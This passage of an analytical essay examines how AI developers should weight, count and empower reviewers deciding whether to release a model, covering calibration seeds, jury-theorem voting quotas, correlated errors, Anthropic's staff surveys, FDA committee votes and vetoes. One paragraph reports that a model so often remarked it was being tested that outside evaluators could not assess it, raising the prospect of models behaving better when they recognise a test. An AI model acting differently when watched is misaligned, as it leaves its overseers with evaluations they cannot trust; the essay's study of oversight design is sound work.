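An AI developer can get seeds from its ordinary work. Before staff run an evaluation, reviewers can register a range for the score. For example, OpenAI's reviewers could have predicted the share of jailbreak requests Astra would refuse, which turned out to be 91.5%. Before red-teaming begins, reviewers can predict how many hours the red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) will need to get past the safeguards. After a release, they can predict how many accounts the company will ban for cyberattacks in the first month.

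These seed questions test different kinds of knowledge. A reviewer who is good at predicting benchmark scores understands the model but may know little about criminals. Questions about incidents after release are closest to the launch question, but their answers arrive late and include only the misuse the company detects. If monitoring misses most attacks, a reviewer who predicted few attacks will look well calibrated.

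The seeds also have to be reasonably independent. Ten scores for one model all depend on how capable that model is, so a reviewer who underestimates it may miss all ten for the same reason, and the calibration score would count ten mistakes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations with related seeds in which a test designed to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of seeds is worth at most about 15 independent ones. A developer should therefore spread its seeds across several models, safeguards and periods rather than simply add more benchmarks.

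More seeds help when they add information. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's weights to combine several language models' answers to exam questions. With five seeds per subject, the combined answers were right 85.85% of the time, slightly less often than with a simpler scheme called global weighting. With 50 seeds per subject, Cooke's weights reached 87.42% and outperformed global weighting. But reviewers tire of answering seeds, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) treats the time this takes as a major drawback of adding more. A launch panel can spread out the work by answering two or three seeds a month instead of all of them in the week before a release.

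Whoever chooses the seed questions can influence the weights without changing anyone's risk estimate. A product manager could choose questions about benchmarks, which favour the engineers who built the model, while a safety team could choose questions about jailbreaks. Someone could also drop an awkward question after seeing the answers. The ice-sheet study shows that leaving out three seed questions can be enough to give a different reviewer the most weight.

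To prevent this, the company's product and safety teams could agree on a large pool of questions, and an outside assessor could draw the seeds from it at random and lock the list before any results arrive. Nobody should answer a question about a test they have run or whose result they have seen.

### From frequent events to catastrophes

A reviewer who predicts jailbreak rates well may still be poor at estimating the chance of thousands of deaths. Jailbreaks are common, and reviewers soon learn whether they were right. A catastrophe might require an attacker to do something nobody has done before, so reviewers may disagree about a step that none of the seed questions covers. The calibration score also doesn't test estimates beyond the 5% and 95% values, so two reviewers can have identical scores even if one puts the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand and the other at one in ten thousand.

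The company would need a very long record to check the small probabilities directly. Suppose one reviewer gives every launch a 1% chance of a serious incident, another gives every launch 3%, and one of them is right. After ten launches without an incident, the odds in favour of the first reviewer rise only by a factor of 0.99¹⁰/0.97¹⁰, or about 1.2. If the company initially thought the two equally likely to be right, it should now give the first reviewer a 55% chance of being right.

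To tell which reviewer is right with less than a 5% chance of error either way, the company would need about 525 independent launches. It would side with the second reviewer if ten or more led to an incident. At one launch a month, this would take almost 44 years, and the models would have changed greatly long before then. The company could collect 525 forecasts sooner by asking about smaller events, but it must then again assume that skill at forecasting those carries over to larger ones.

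In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament comparing experts with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the forecasts on short-term questions whose answers were known by then. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, so their records gave no good reason to prefer either group's extinction estimate.

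Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did in July 2025. Superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics. A company that gave them extra weight for that reputation would have made its forecast of this event worse.

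The institute's 2026 results suggest that this error has persisted. In a report on the future of AI research, it wrote that recent benchmark scores implied the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. If both groups expect new abilities too late, giving one group more weight won't correct their shared error.

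Track records are more useful for the parts of an estimate that resemble the seeds. In an earlier example, two reviewers agreed that each attack had a 0.1% chance of causing severe harm, but one expected ten attacks a year and the other expected thirty. Equal weights give 20 attacks and a risk just under 2%, so the company releases the model. Suppose the second reviewer has predicted past attacks much better and gets 90% of the weight on that question. The expected number rises to 28 and the risk to about 2.8%, so the company holds the model. The company should keep equal weights for the 0.1% estimate, because the record doesn't measure how well either reviewer judges the chance of severe harm.

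The panel should also keep a reviewer's evidence when it reduces their weight. If reviewer B has watched a safeguard fail, the panel needs to examine that failure, however badly B did on the seed questions.

### Seniority and confidence are poor substitutes

In a panel of specialists, age, experience and reputation among colleagues rarely predict who will do best. A company that has just started collecting seeds has no records to use, and may be tempted to give more weight to confident reviewers, or to senior ones because seniority is easy to observe. Experience does matter when the gap is large. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens in which teachers at a technical training institution scored much better than their students on technical questions. But everyone on a launch panel is already a specialist.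 Senior reviewers may also hold shares in the company or be responsible for the product.

Self-rated confidence can vary from question to question, which lets a virologist claim more weight on pathogens than on malware, but overconfident people claim too much. In the table, B gave the narrower ranges and was usually wrong. Weighting by the information score alone would give B about 68% of the total weight and raise the pooled estimate from 10.5% to about 14%.

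One version of the classical model multiplies an expert's calibration score by their information score for each question separately. Experts can therefore reduce their own weight on a question by giving a wide range when they know little, but an expert with a bad record gains almost no weight by giving a narrow one. According to Cooke, anecdotal evidence suggests that this version works better as experts get more training in judging probabilities.

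Until a company has a few dozen varied seeds for each reviewer, equal weights are safer. It can still calculate performance weights and show the chief executive when using them would change the decision.

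## Count votes when reviewers share the same blind spots

If every reviewer gets equal weight, a company can use the simpler method of asking each one whether to release or hold the model and counting the answers. It then has to choose a quota, the number of objections needed to hold the model. It also has to judge how much to trust five matching votes when all five reviewers have read the same test results.

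### Why a majority can be more accurate than its members

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, in 1785. It applies when voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability p, p is above one half, and their errors are independent. For an odd number of voters n, the majority's chance of being right is the sum of this expression for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n:

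C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If five reviewers are each right 70% of the time, there is a 30.9% chance that exactly three are right, a 36.0% chance that four are, and a 16.8% chance that all five are, so the majority is right 84% of the time. A majority of 25 such reviewers would be right about 98% of the time, approaching 100% as the panel grows.

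The theorem works in reverse when p is below one half. If each of five reviewers is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding reviewers lowers that figure further. A good overall record can hide this problem. If nine models in ten are safe, a reviewer who always votes to release is right 90% of the time but never catches a dangerous model. The company therefore needs to know how often its reviewers are right about dangerous models, because if each reviewer spots only 40% of them, a majority vote will spot even fewer.

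### How many objections should hold a model

A simple majority makes sense if both mistakes are equally bad and both answers were equally likely at the start, but neither is true of a launch decision. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush in 1982, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman in 1984, worked out the best way to combine the votes of people with different levels of skill. Ruth Ben-Yashar and Nitzan generalised this in 1997 to cover unequal losses, unequal starting odds, and voters who are better at recognising one answer than the other.

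For reviewers of equal skill, the derivation is short. Let q be the share of models that are dangerous. Each objection multiplies the odds of danger by p/(1 − p), and each vote to release divides them by the same amount. After k objections from n reviewers, the odds are:

q/(1 − q) × (p/(1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ

As before, the company should hold the model when these odds exceed H/L, the inverse of the loss ratio. Solving for k gives the quota:

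k > n/2 − ln(qL / ((1 − q)H)) / (2 ln(p/(1 − p)))

Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, five reviewers are each right 80% of the time, and L = 49H, which gives the usual 2% release threshold. The right-hand side is 1.89, so two objections should be enough to hold the model. The probability of danger is 2.7% if two reviewers object and 0.17% if one does.

The table compares three rules. The last column anticipates a case in which the reviewers often make the same mistake.

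| Rule for holding the model | Dangerous models released | Safe models held | Expected loss, independent errors | Expected loss, errors shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three objections (majority) | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.34H | 0.75H |
| Two objections | 0.7% | 26% | 0.27H | 0.71H |
| One objection | 0.03% | 67% | 0.61H | 0.88H |

The majority rule releases about one dangerous model in 17. A quota of two objections releases about one in 150, but it also holds more than a quarter of the safe models. Letting a single objection block release holds two-thirds of the safe models, which costs more than the extra protection is worth. Holding every model would cost 0.9H, so the single-objection rule isn't much better than never releasing anything.

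Each quota is best over a wide range of loss ratios. In this example, a quota of three objections is best for ratios between 2.25 and 36, two for ratios between 36 and 576, and one for ratios between 576 and 9,216. A company that can't say whether its ratio is 50 or 500 can still be confident in a quota of two.

The best quota also increases with reviewers' skill, which may seem odd. It rises to three if they are right 90% of the time and falls to one if they are right only 60% of the time, because votes to release from poor judges give the company little reassurance.

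When reviewers differ in skill, the best rule weights each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the reviewer is right. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% reviewer outweighs five 60% reviewers combined. Like calibration weights, these weights require long track records.

The general version matters most when objections are rare and usually well founded. Suppose each reviewer objects to 60% of dangerous models but only 5% of safe ones. An objection then multiplies the odds of danger by 12, while a vote to release multiplies them by about 0.42. One objection and four votes to release leave a 4% probability of danger, so a single objection is enough to hold the model. This is the best statistical case for giving a reviewer a veto.

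The company should calculate these rates from its reviewers' actual votes. In the earlier example of five estimates from 0.1% to 20%, each reviewer objected if their own estimate exceeded 2%. That threshold already reflected the loss ratio, so reviewers would probably object to more safe models than if they voted on whether danger was more likely than not. Lowering the quota without allowing for this would count the same caution twice. A reviewer who knows the quota may also vote tactically, which these formulas don't account for.

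### When reviewers make the same mistake

Suppose that half the time the five reviewers vote as before, and the other half they all rely on one piece of evidence, such as a benchmark, that is right 80% of the time. When they share the evidence, they all vote the same way, so the quota makes no difference and the expected loss is 1.16H, which is worse than holding every model. The last column of the table shows the average loss across the two cases.

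Shared errors add about 0.45H to the loss under the quota of two. Choosing that quota over a majority reduces the loss by only 0.07H when errors are independent and 0.03H when they are shared half the time. If a company's reviewers all read the same report, their shared errors are a bigger problem than its choice of voting rule.

Fewer reviewers would do better if their errors were independent. Two such reviewers, each right 80% of the time, would give an expected loss of 0.52H if one objection were enough to hold the model. That is lower than the expected loss with five reviewers who share their evidence half the time, under any of the three rules.

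Shared errors also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence of safety. If reviewers' errors are independent, five votes to release leave a 0.01% probability of danger. If errors are shared half the time, that probability is 1.9%, barely under the threshold. Under the same assumption, four votes to release and one objection leave only 0.17%, because the objection shows that the reviewers were not all following the same evidence. If they shared evidence slightly more often, a unanimous vote to release would put the probability over the threshold and be a reason to hold the model. The chair should respond to easy unanimity by asking what everyone relied on, because if a rule rewarded a single objection, reviewers would soon make token ones.

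A formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of how much repetition a panel contains. If every pair of reviewers has errors with correlation r, the average of n estimates is as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The correlation in the example is 0.5, so five reviewers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Ten would be equivalent to 1.8, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/r, or two. The formula is exact for the variance of an average and only a guide for votes, but it shows why enlarging a panel helps little when its members think alike.

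Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the jury theorem can hold even when votes are correlated. A majority is still more accurate than its typical member if the average correlation stays below a limit that depends on the group's size and its members' accuracy. In the example, five independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time give a majority that is right 94% of the time. Sharing evidence half the time reduces that to 87%, which is still better than a single reviewer but by only half as much.

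Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann (2013) found a stricter limit. They argue that voters who share evidence, training or circumstances can be independent only after we account for those common causes. When the shared evidence is misleading, most voters will be wrong together. As a group grows, its accuracy therefore approaches a ceiling below 100%, set by how often the shared evidence is misleading. In the example, the ceiling is 90%, even with a thousand reviewers.

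Sharing evidence can still help reviewers. If five reviewers each find something different and tell one another, they may all reach the same conclusion, and it could be the best one available. But their agreement adds nothing to the evidence they pooled. The harm comes when the company treats their votes as five separate confirmations, or when the reviewers had only one piece of evidence to begin with.

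### Where one company's reviewers get their shared errors

Reviewers at one developer often depend on the same test suite and the same summary of its results. They may also have the same deadline, own stock in the company and agree on which dangers are realistic. Increasingly, they also use the same AI system. Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. Anthropic didn't think this posed a significant risk, since it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. But an ordinary bug that the model introduced or missed could have distorted the scores for every reviewer who read them.

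The same document describes an internal check in which specialist teams wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, and a separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed and criticised it. This review can catch bad reasoning, but it's less likely to catch a faulty measurement, because the critics start from the other teams' findings.

Outside evaluators with their own tests are the obvious remedy for shared blind spots. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An outside vote adds most when the evaluator chooses the tests, runs them on its own equipment and reaches a finding before seeing the developer's.

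An outside reviewer with too little time may add almost nothing. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, points out that the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of the model, which he thought was enough only for limited automated tests. Apollo Research could not reach a formal assessment in the time it had because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, inside and outside testers can all be wrong in the same direction. The panel then needs a different kind of evidence, such as records of how staff have used the model in ordinary work.

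A cheaper option is to make a company's own reviewers less likely to share blind spots. The company could have two teams build tests for the same danger without consulting each other, and ask one reviewer to read the raw transcripts without the summary. It can also check past questions with verifiable answers to see how often the same reviewers were wrong on the same ones.

### Anthropic's staff survey

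Anthropic has used a count of staff opinions as the main evidence for a finding about risk. It wanted to know whether its models had reached AI R&D-4, the threshold at which a model can do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. Models had begun to pass most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so Anthropic asked its staff.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical employees, most of them from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, after they had each spent more than two hours evaluating the model on their own work. The company would rule out that the model had crossed the threshold if fewer than half of the participants believed it could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. Two participants called the model a near-complete replacement, with caveats, but none thought it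 had crossed the threshold.

The majority criterion is far too lax for ruling something out, because eight of the 18 respondents could have said yes without breaching it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each respondent would say yes 40% of the time about a model that had crossed the threshold and 5% of the time about one that had not. If 16 people answered independently and four said yes, a starting probability of 10% that the model had crossed the threshold would rise to about 65%. Correlated answers would weaken that conclusion, but also the reassurance from the people who said no.

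Anthropic asked 16 employees, including people who were not heavy users, whether Claude Opus 4.6 was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two said the model could already do the job. This time the company set no criterion in advance, though it expected a model over the threshold to draw "many affirmative responses".

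Staff then contacted all five people who had said yes. Anthropic reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 of 16. Staff had good reason to check, because several of the five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. But nobody reported checking the eleven who had said no. If people misread the question in both directions, correcting only the yes answers leaves the mistaken no answers in the count. Anthropic could have followed up with all 16, using the same neutral wording.

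The evaluator METR reviewed the argument that Anthropic built on this survey in its February 2026 Risk Report. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. According to the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one had not answered.

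METR rated both the miscount and the coarse answer choices as significant issues. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the count would still have been 0 of 16 if all 16 people had believed there was a 40% chance. thezvi similarly argued that a company that must rule out a threshold has failed to do so if its staff think there is even a 10% chance that the model has crossed it. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

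The survey's wording may also have biased everyone in the same direction. Its title referred to the safety level at stake, its opening described the answers as a main input to ruling that level in or out, and the key table had questions about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR rated the wording as a minor issue, along with the follow-ups and the small sample. Thezvi suspected that the follow-ups in effect reminded staff which answer the company wanted. METR had no reason to think staff had felt strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

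METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they overrated the model, so a low count would be more reassuring than it looked. However, the trial used older tools, and staff could now share a tendency to underrate AI instead.

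METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Without this outside evidence, METR would likely have disagreed. Anthropic's right to veto publication was a limit of the review, but the company did not use it and made no redactions.

A wrong count would also have done less damage than readers might expect from the argument over it. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to maintain its existing level of security and explain how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. The company prepared a report on those risks anyway, because ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was so hard.

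In its next survey, Anthropic asked 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, but this time it published them without holding one. That is better practice because readers can see the disagreement.

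By then the threshold had also changed to require a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or one that dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The survey's question about entry-level staff no longer matched it. The finding was based mainly on a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the safety policy, who drew on the company's daily use of the model and conversations with employees. One person can weigh the reasons behind each answer, which are lost when votes are only counted. But the company then adopts that person's errors, and Anthropic conceded that the basis for the judgement was hard to make clear to others.

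Anthropic's August 2026 report included scores on a test of how well models can substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for an unreleased model. It's unclear whether the test has replaced the survey. A score avoids some of the problems of opinion polls, but someone still has to decide what score crosses the threshold.

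### What drug regulators do with votes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more experience with counting expert votes. Its committees of outside specialists advise on drugs whose evidence is in doubt, and they vote in public. Members used to vote one after another, so the last to vote knew how the others had voted. In 2007 the agency switched to simultaneous voting, after which each member's vote is made public by name and the member explains it.

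When reviewers vote one after another, their independent judgements can become correlated. Suppose the first two of our five reviewers vote to release. A third who has found a problem may reasonably think that two colleagues are more likely to be right than one, and vote with them. The fourth and fifth then see three votes to release, although only the first two show what the voters themselves thought. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the first two will both clear a dangerous model 4% of the time, and if the others follow, it will be released. If the reviewers voted simultaneously and two objections were enough to block a release, the company would release only 0.7% of dangerous models.

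The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord studied FDA committee votes and found evidence that members who voted in turn followed those before them. That finding depends on their statistical model, because members who sat through the same presentations would often agree anyway. Simultaneous voting can't remove that kind of agreement, but it takes no extra effort, so a launch panel should use it whenever it votes.

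The FDA treats the votes as advice. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross reported in 2019 that the agency disagreed with its committees in 22% of decisions between 2008 and 2015, and was more restrictive than they were in three-quarters of those cases. C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues (2023) studied votes from 2010 to 2021 and found the opposite tendency on approvals, with the agency approving 97% of the drugs that committees favoured but turning down only 67% of those they opposed. The two studies may differ because they counted different kinds of question and followed the decisions for different lengths of time. For a company, the direction of a disagreement matters more than how often it happens, because releasing a model that the panel opposed risks a larger loss than the delay from holding one it cleared.

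The FDA's best-known departure from an advisory committee's vote concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Only one of the drug's two large trials had found a benefit. In November 2020, the agency asked the committee whether it was reasonable to treat that trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The agency approved the drug in June 2021, and three members of the committee resigned.

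The committee could have been wrong despite being nearly unanimous, because all its members had studied the same two trials. Patients had few alternatives, so refusing a drug that worked would also have done serious harm. The agency's decision was weaker in that it changed the question. It had asked whether the drug slowed patients' decline, but approved it for removing amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, because it considered this reasonably likely to bring a benefit. The committee had not voted on whether that was enough for approval. A company can make the same mistake if its reviewers vote on whether the safeguards are sufficient and an executive then releases the model because a competitor's is just as dangerous. When the grounds for release change after a vote, the panel needs to vote again.

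## Give one reviewer the power to stop a launch

If one objection is enough to hold back a model, every reviewer has a veto. A company can instead give a veto to one person, such as its head of biosecurity, and count everyone else's votes as usual.

The first argument for a veto is that one reviewer may see something the others can't check in time. A virologist might notice that a model's answer solves a problem that has always stopped amateurs, while four software engineers see a page of ordinary biology. The engineers would outvote the virologist, and the model would be released before they had learned enough to judge the answer.

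The second is that a company can usually undo a hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The company also released a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra within two months of shelving Astra. Neither decision is known to have come from one person's veto, but both show that a hold can be short.

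### Wrongful holds grow with the panel

If each of n reviewers independently objects to 5% of safe models, the chance that at least one objects to a given safe model is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 23% with five reviewers, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. This can happen even if every reviewer is reasonable, since each one clears 19 out of 20 safe models.

Each extra veto also catches fewer additional dangerous models than the one before. Under the table's assumptions, each reviewer objects to 60% of dangerous models, 10% of models are dangerous and the loss ratio is 49.

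| Reviewers with a veto | Safe models held | Dangerous models released | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 2.0H |
| 3 | 14% | 6.4% | 0.44H |
| 5 | 23% | 1.0% | 0.25H |
| 10 | 40% | 0.01% | 0.36H |
| 20 | 64% | Almost none | 0.58H |

Five vetoes give the lowest loss here. Adding five more would stop about one more in every hundred dangerous models, but would also hold roughly one more in every six safe ones. A company that wants more opinions can add reviewers without giving them vetoes.

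If the reviewers tend to object to the same models, each added reviewer causes fewer wrongful holds but also catches fewer dangerous models. If all five rely on one test and always agree, they hold only 5% of safe models but release 40% of dangerous ones.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of choosing projects when everyone makes mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone approves it. In a polyarchy, any one person can approve it, and a project that one person rejects goes to another. A panel whose members all have vetoes is a hierarchy in this sense, even if they are equal in rank.

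If two reviewers each independently approve a model with probability a, a hierarchy, which requires both approvals, releases it with probability a². A polyarchy, which requires only one, releases it with probability a(2 − a). If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the hierarchy releases 64% of safe models and 4% of dangerous ones, while the polyarchy releases 96% of safe models and 36% of dangerous ones.

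The two arrangements give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so Sah and Stiglitz ask what the organisation should do after a split decision. If it should go ahead, one approval is enough to launch; otherwise, both reviewers must approve. When two equally good reviewers disagree about a model, their votes cancel out and the probability of danger returns to the initial 10%. Holding the model is then better than launching it if the loss ratio is above 9.

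In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the analysis to larger groups. They found that the number of approvals required should rise as a committee grows, but by less than the number of new members. If any member can veto, each new member adds one required approval, which is too many. A panel that grows from five to ten should therefore tolerate more objections.

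In their hierarchy, each level reviews only what the level below has approved, which saves work. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a five-level hierarchy needs an average of 1.25 reviews for a dangerous model and 3.4 for a safe one, while a committee of five always needs five. But the hierarchy takes longer because each level waits for the one below. A company with only days before a launch should ask all its veto holders at the same time.

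Their earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be the more plausible ones. That is a good reason to keep vetoes out of routine releases, but a weaker reason to do without them for the most dangerous models, because few ordinary business projects could lose 49 times what a good one would earn. The theory also assumes that people tell one another only whether they approve, whereas a launch panel can hear why someone objects, which can be much more useful.

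### Whose estimate decides

The opposite of a veto is the power to go ahead alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. The most optimistic nation therefore decides for everyone, and the more nations there are, the more likely it is that one of them has badly overestimated the benefits. This problem, which the paper calls the unilateralist’s curse, arises even if every nation cares only about the common good and none is biased.

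In their model, each party's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, each party has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four parties and 58% with five.

A veto reverses this, so the most pessimistic estimate decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and treat it as the same problem in reverse. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. If a launch's value is one standard deviation above zero, five veto holders have a 58% chance of blocking it by mistake. Giving each of the five launch reviewers a veto instead of the power to release alone would shift the decision from the 0.1% estimate to the 20% estimate.

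Veto holders can partly correct for this themselves. Before objecting, a reviewer should imagine that everyone else has examined the risk and wants to launch, and ask whether it still looks too high. In one version of the mathematical model with four parties, the best policy is to act alone only if you estimate the net benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero. By symmetry, a veto holder should object only if the estimate is at least that far below zero. This assumes that gains and losses are equally likely at the start and that everyone's information is equally good, so a reviewer who alone saw a safeguard fail has much less reason to hold back an objection.

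A veto inside one company does not stop a rival from launching. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about national laws, which can restrain people within each country but leave the most optimistic country free to act. Sah and Stiglitz call this structure a "polyarchy of hierarchies", in which every level inside a firm has to approve a project, but the project goes ahead if any one firm approves it. They think this structure loosely resembles a market economy.

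Suppose five companies have each built a model with the same dangerous ability. Each company has five reviewers, each of whom independently objects to 60% of dangerous models. If all five companies decide by majority vote, there is an 85% chance that at least one releases its model. If one company instead lets any single reviewer veto a launch, the chance falls only to 79%. If all five do, it falls to 5%.

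A company's own veto is most useful when its model can do something that rivals' models cannot. If several companies could release models with the same dangerous ability, they would have to agree on a rule for it. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until a conference the next year could agree on safety guidelines.

### When one objection is enough

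Setting the quota to one in the earlier voting formula gives the loss ratio above which a single objection should hold a model:

L/H > ((1 − q)/q) × (p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻²

Here q is the share of models that are dangerous, p is the chance that each reviewer is right, and n is the number of reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz derived an equivalent condition for requiring unanimous approval. If 10% of models are dangerous and reviewers are right 80% of the time, the ratio must exceed 9 × 4, or 36, for a panel of three and 9 × 4³, or 576, for a panel of five. At the usual ratio of 49, one objection should therefore hold the model on a panel of three but not on a panel of five, where four votes to release outweigh it.

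These figures depend heavily on how accurate the reviewers are.

| Each reviewer is right | Ratio needed, panel of three | Ratio needed, panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 14 | 30 |
| 70% | 21 | 114 |
| 80% | 36 | 576 |
| 90% | 81 | 6,561 |

The required ratio, like the best quota, rises with reviewers' accuracy. For a panel of five, it is five times higher if reviewers are right about rare dangers 80% of the time rather than 70%, and companies are unlikely to know which figure fits their own reviewers. The ratio also rises as dangerous models become rarer, from 576 if 10% of models are dangerous to 6,336 if 1% are.

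The required ratio also depends on which kind of mistake reviewers tend to make. If they object to 60% of dangerous models but only 5% of safe ones, it is about 4 for a panel of three, 24 for a panel of five and 1,800 for a panel of ten. At a ratio of 49, one objection is enough to stop a launch if the panel has five such reviewers, as before, but not if it has ten.

Independence can matter even more. If four reviewers are each right 80% of the time but all rely on the same test summary, their four votes to release count as one. An equally accurate fifth reviewer who objects on separate evidence cancels that vote, and the required ratio falls from 576 to 9. If the four instead form two pairs, each sharing evidence, the ratio falls to 36. Shared errors don't always lower the ratio, though. It stays at 576 in the earlier example, where either all five reviewers copied one benchmark or all five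 judged independently.

When only one reviewer objects, the chair should ask what that reviewer saw that the others didn't, and how many separate sources the others used.

### How people use the power to stop

Many industrial companies already give this power to their most junior staff. The magazine Safety+Health describes stop-work authority as a policy that lets any worker shut down operations when conditions are hazardous. Workers often hesitate to use it. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, lists reasons such as being new to the crew, feeling intimidated and hearing colleagues say they have always done the job this way. *Reinforcing Stop-Work Authority the Right Way*, a column for petroleum engineers in JPT, says many front-line employees are too reluctant to stop a job, however often their managers encourage them.

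Research on stop-work authority is mostly qualitative. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, found that stopping depends on technical, social and procedural conditions as well as on a worker's willingness. They concluded that formal authority needs a workplace that supports it. Greenshields (2017), in *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, found that stop-work schemes operate differently from how companies describe them, but this was a student thesis based on six interviews.

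*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports that workers often stopped work, but usually to decide how to do the job rather than to prevent an accident. Written procedures rarely led to a stop. There seem to be no good figures on how often workers use their formal power to stop work, or how often they are right to use it.

A launch veto can delay a release by months instead of an hour, and the danger is harder to see than a frayed cable, so reviewers are probably more reluctant to use it. If each of the five reviewers in the first table used the veto only half the times they thought it justified, the panel would release 17% of dangerous models instead of 1%. The expected loss would rise from 0.25H to 0.93H, slightly worse than never releasing anything. A company that grants a veto must therefore protect the careers of people who use it.

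Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest that such a board might be able to veto a model's deployment, or at least delay it. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but a company that ignores them faces at most contractual liability. An internal board's decisions are very hard, perhaps impossible, to make legally binding. At the time, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions, and it ruled on social media posts, not model releases. At OpenAI, a four-person panel led by Zico Kolter can halt a release, according to Fortune (2025), but that power belongs to the panel rather than to a single reviewer.

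A company can also bypass a board by not consulting it. In 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may fail to act if it needs too large a majority or quorum. If the company needs the board's approval to launch, that failure holds the model back, but if the board can only intervene to stop a launch, the model goes out.

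### Limit what the veto can do

A company can reduce wrongful holds by limiting each reviewer's veto to their own field. If 60% of each reviewer's objections to safe models concern their own field, a panel of five would hold 14% of safe models instead of 23%. But nobody may then have a veto over a danger that spans two fields, such as a cyberattack on a laboratory that stores pathogens. In such cases, the company could let two reviewers from different fields hold a model jointly.

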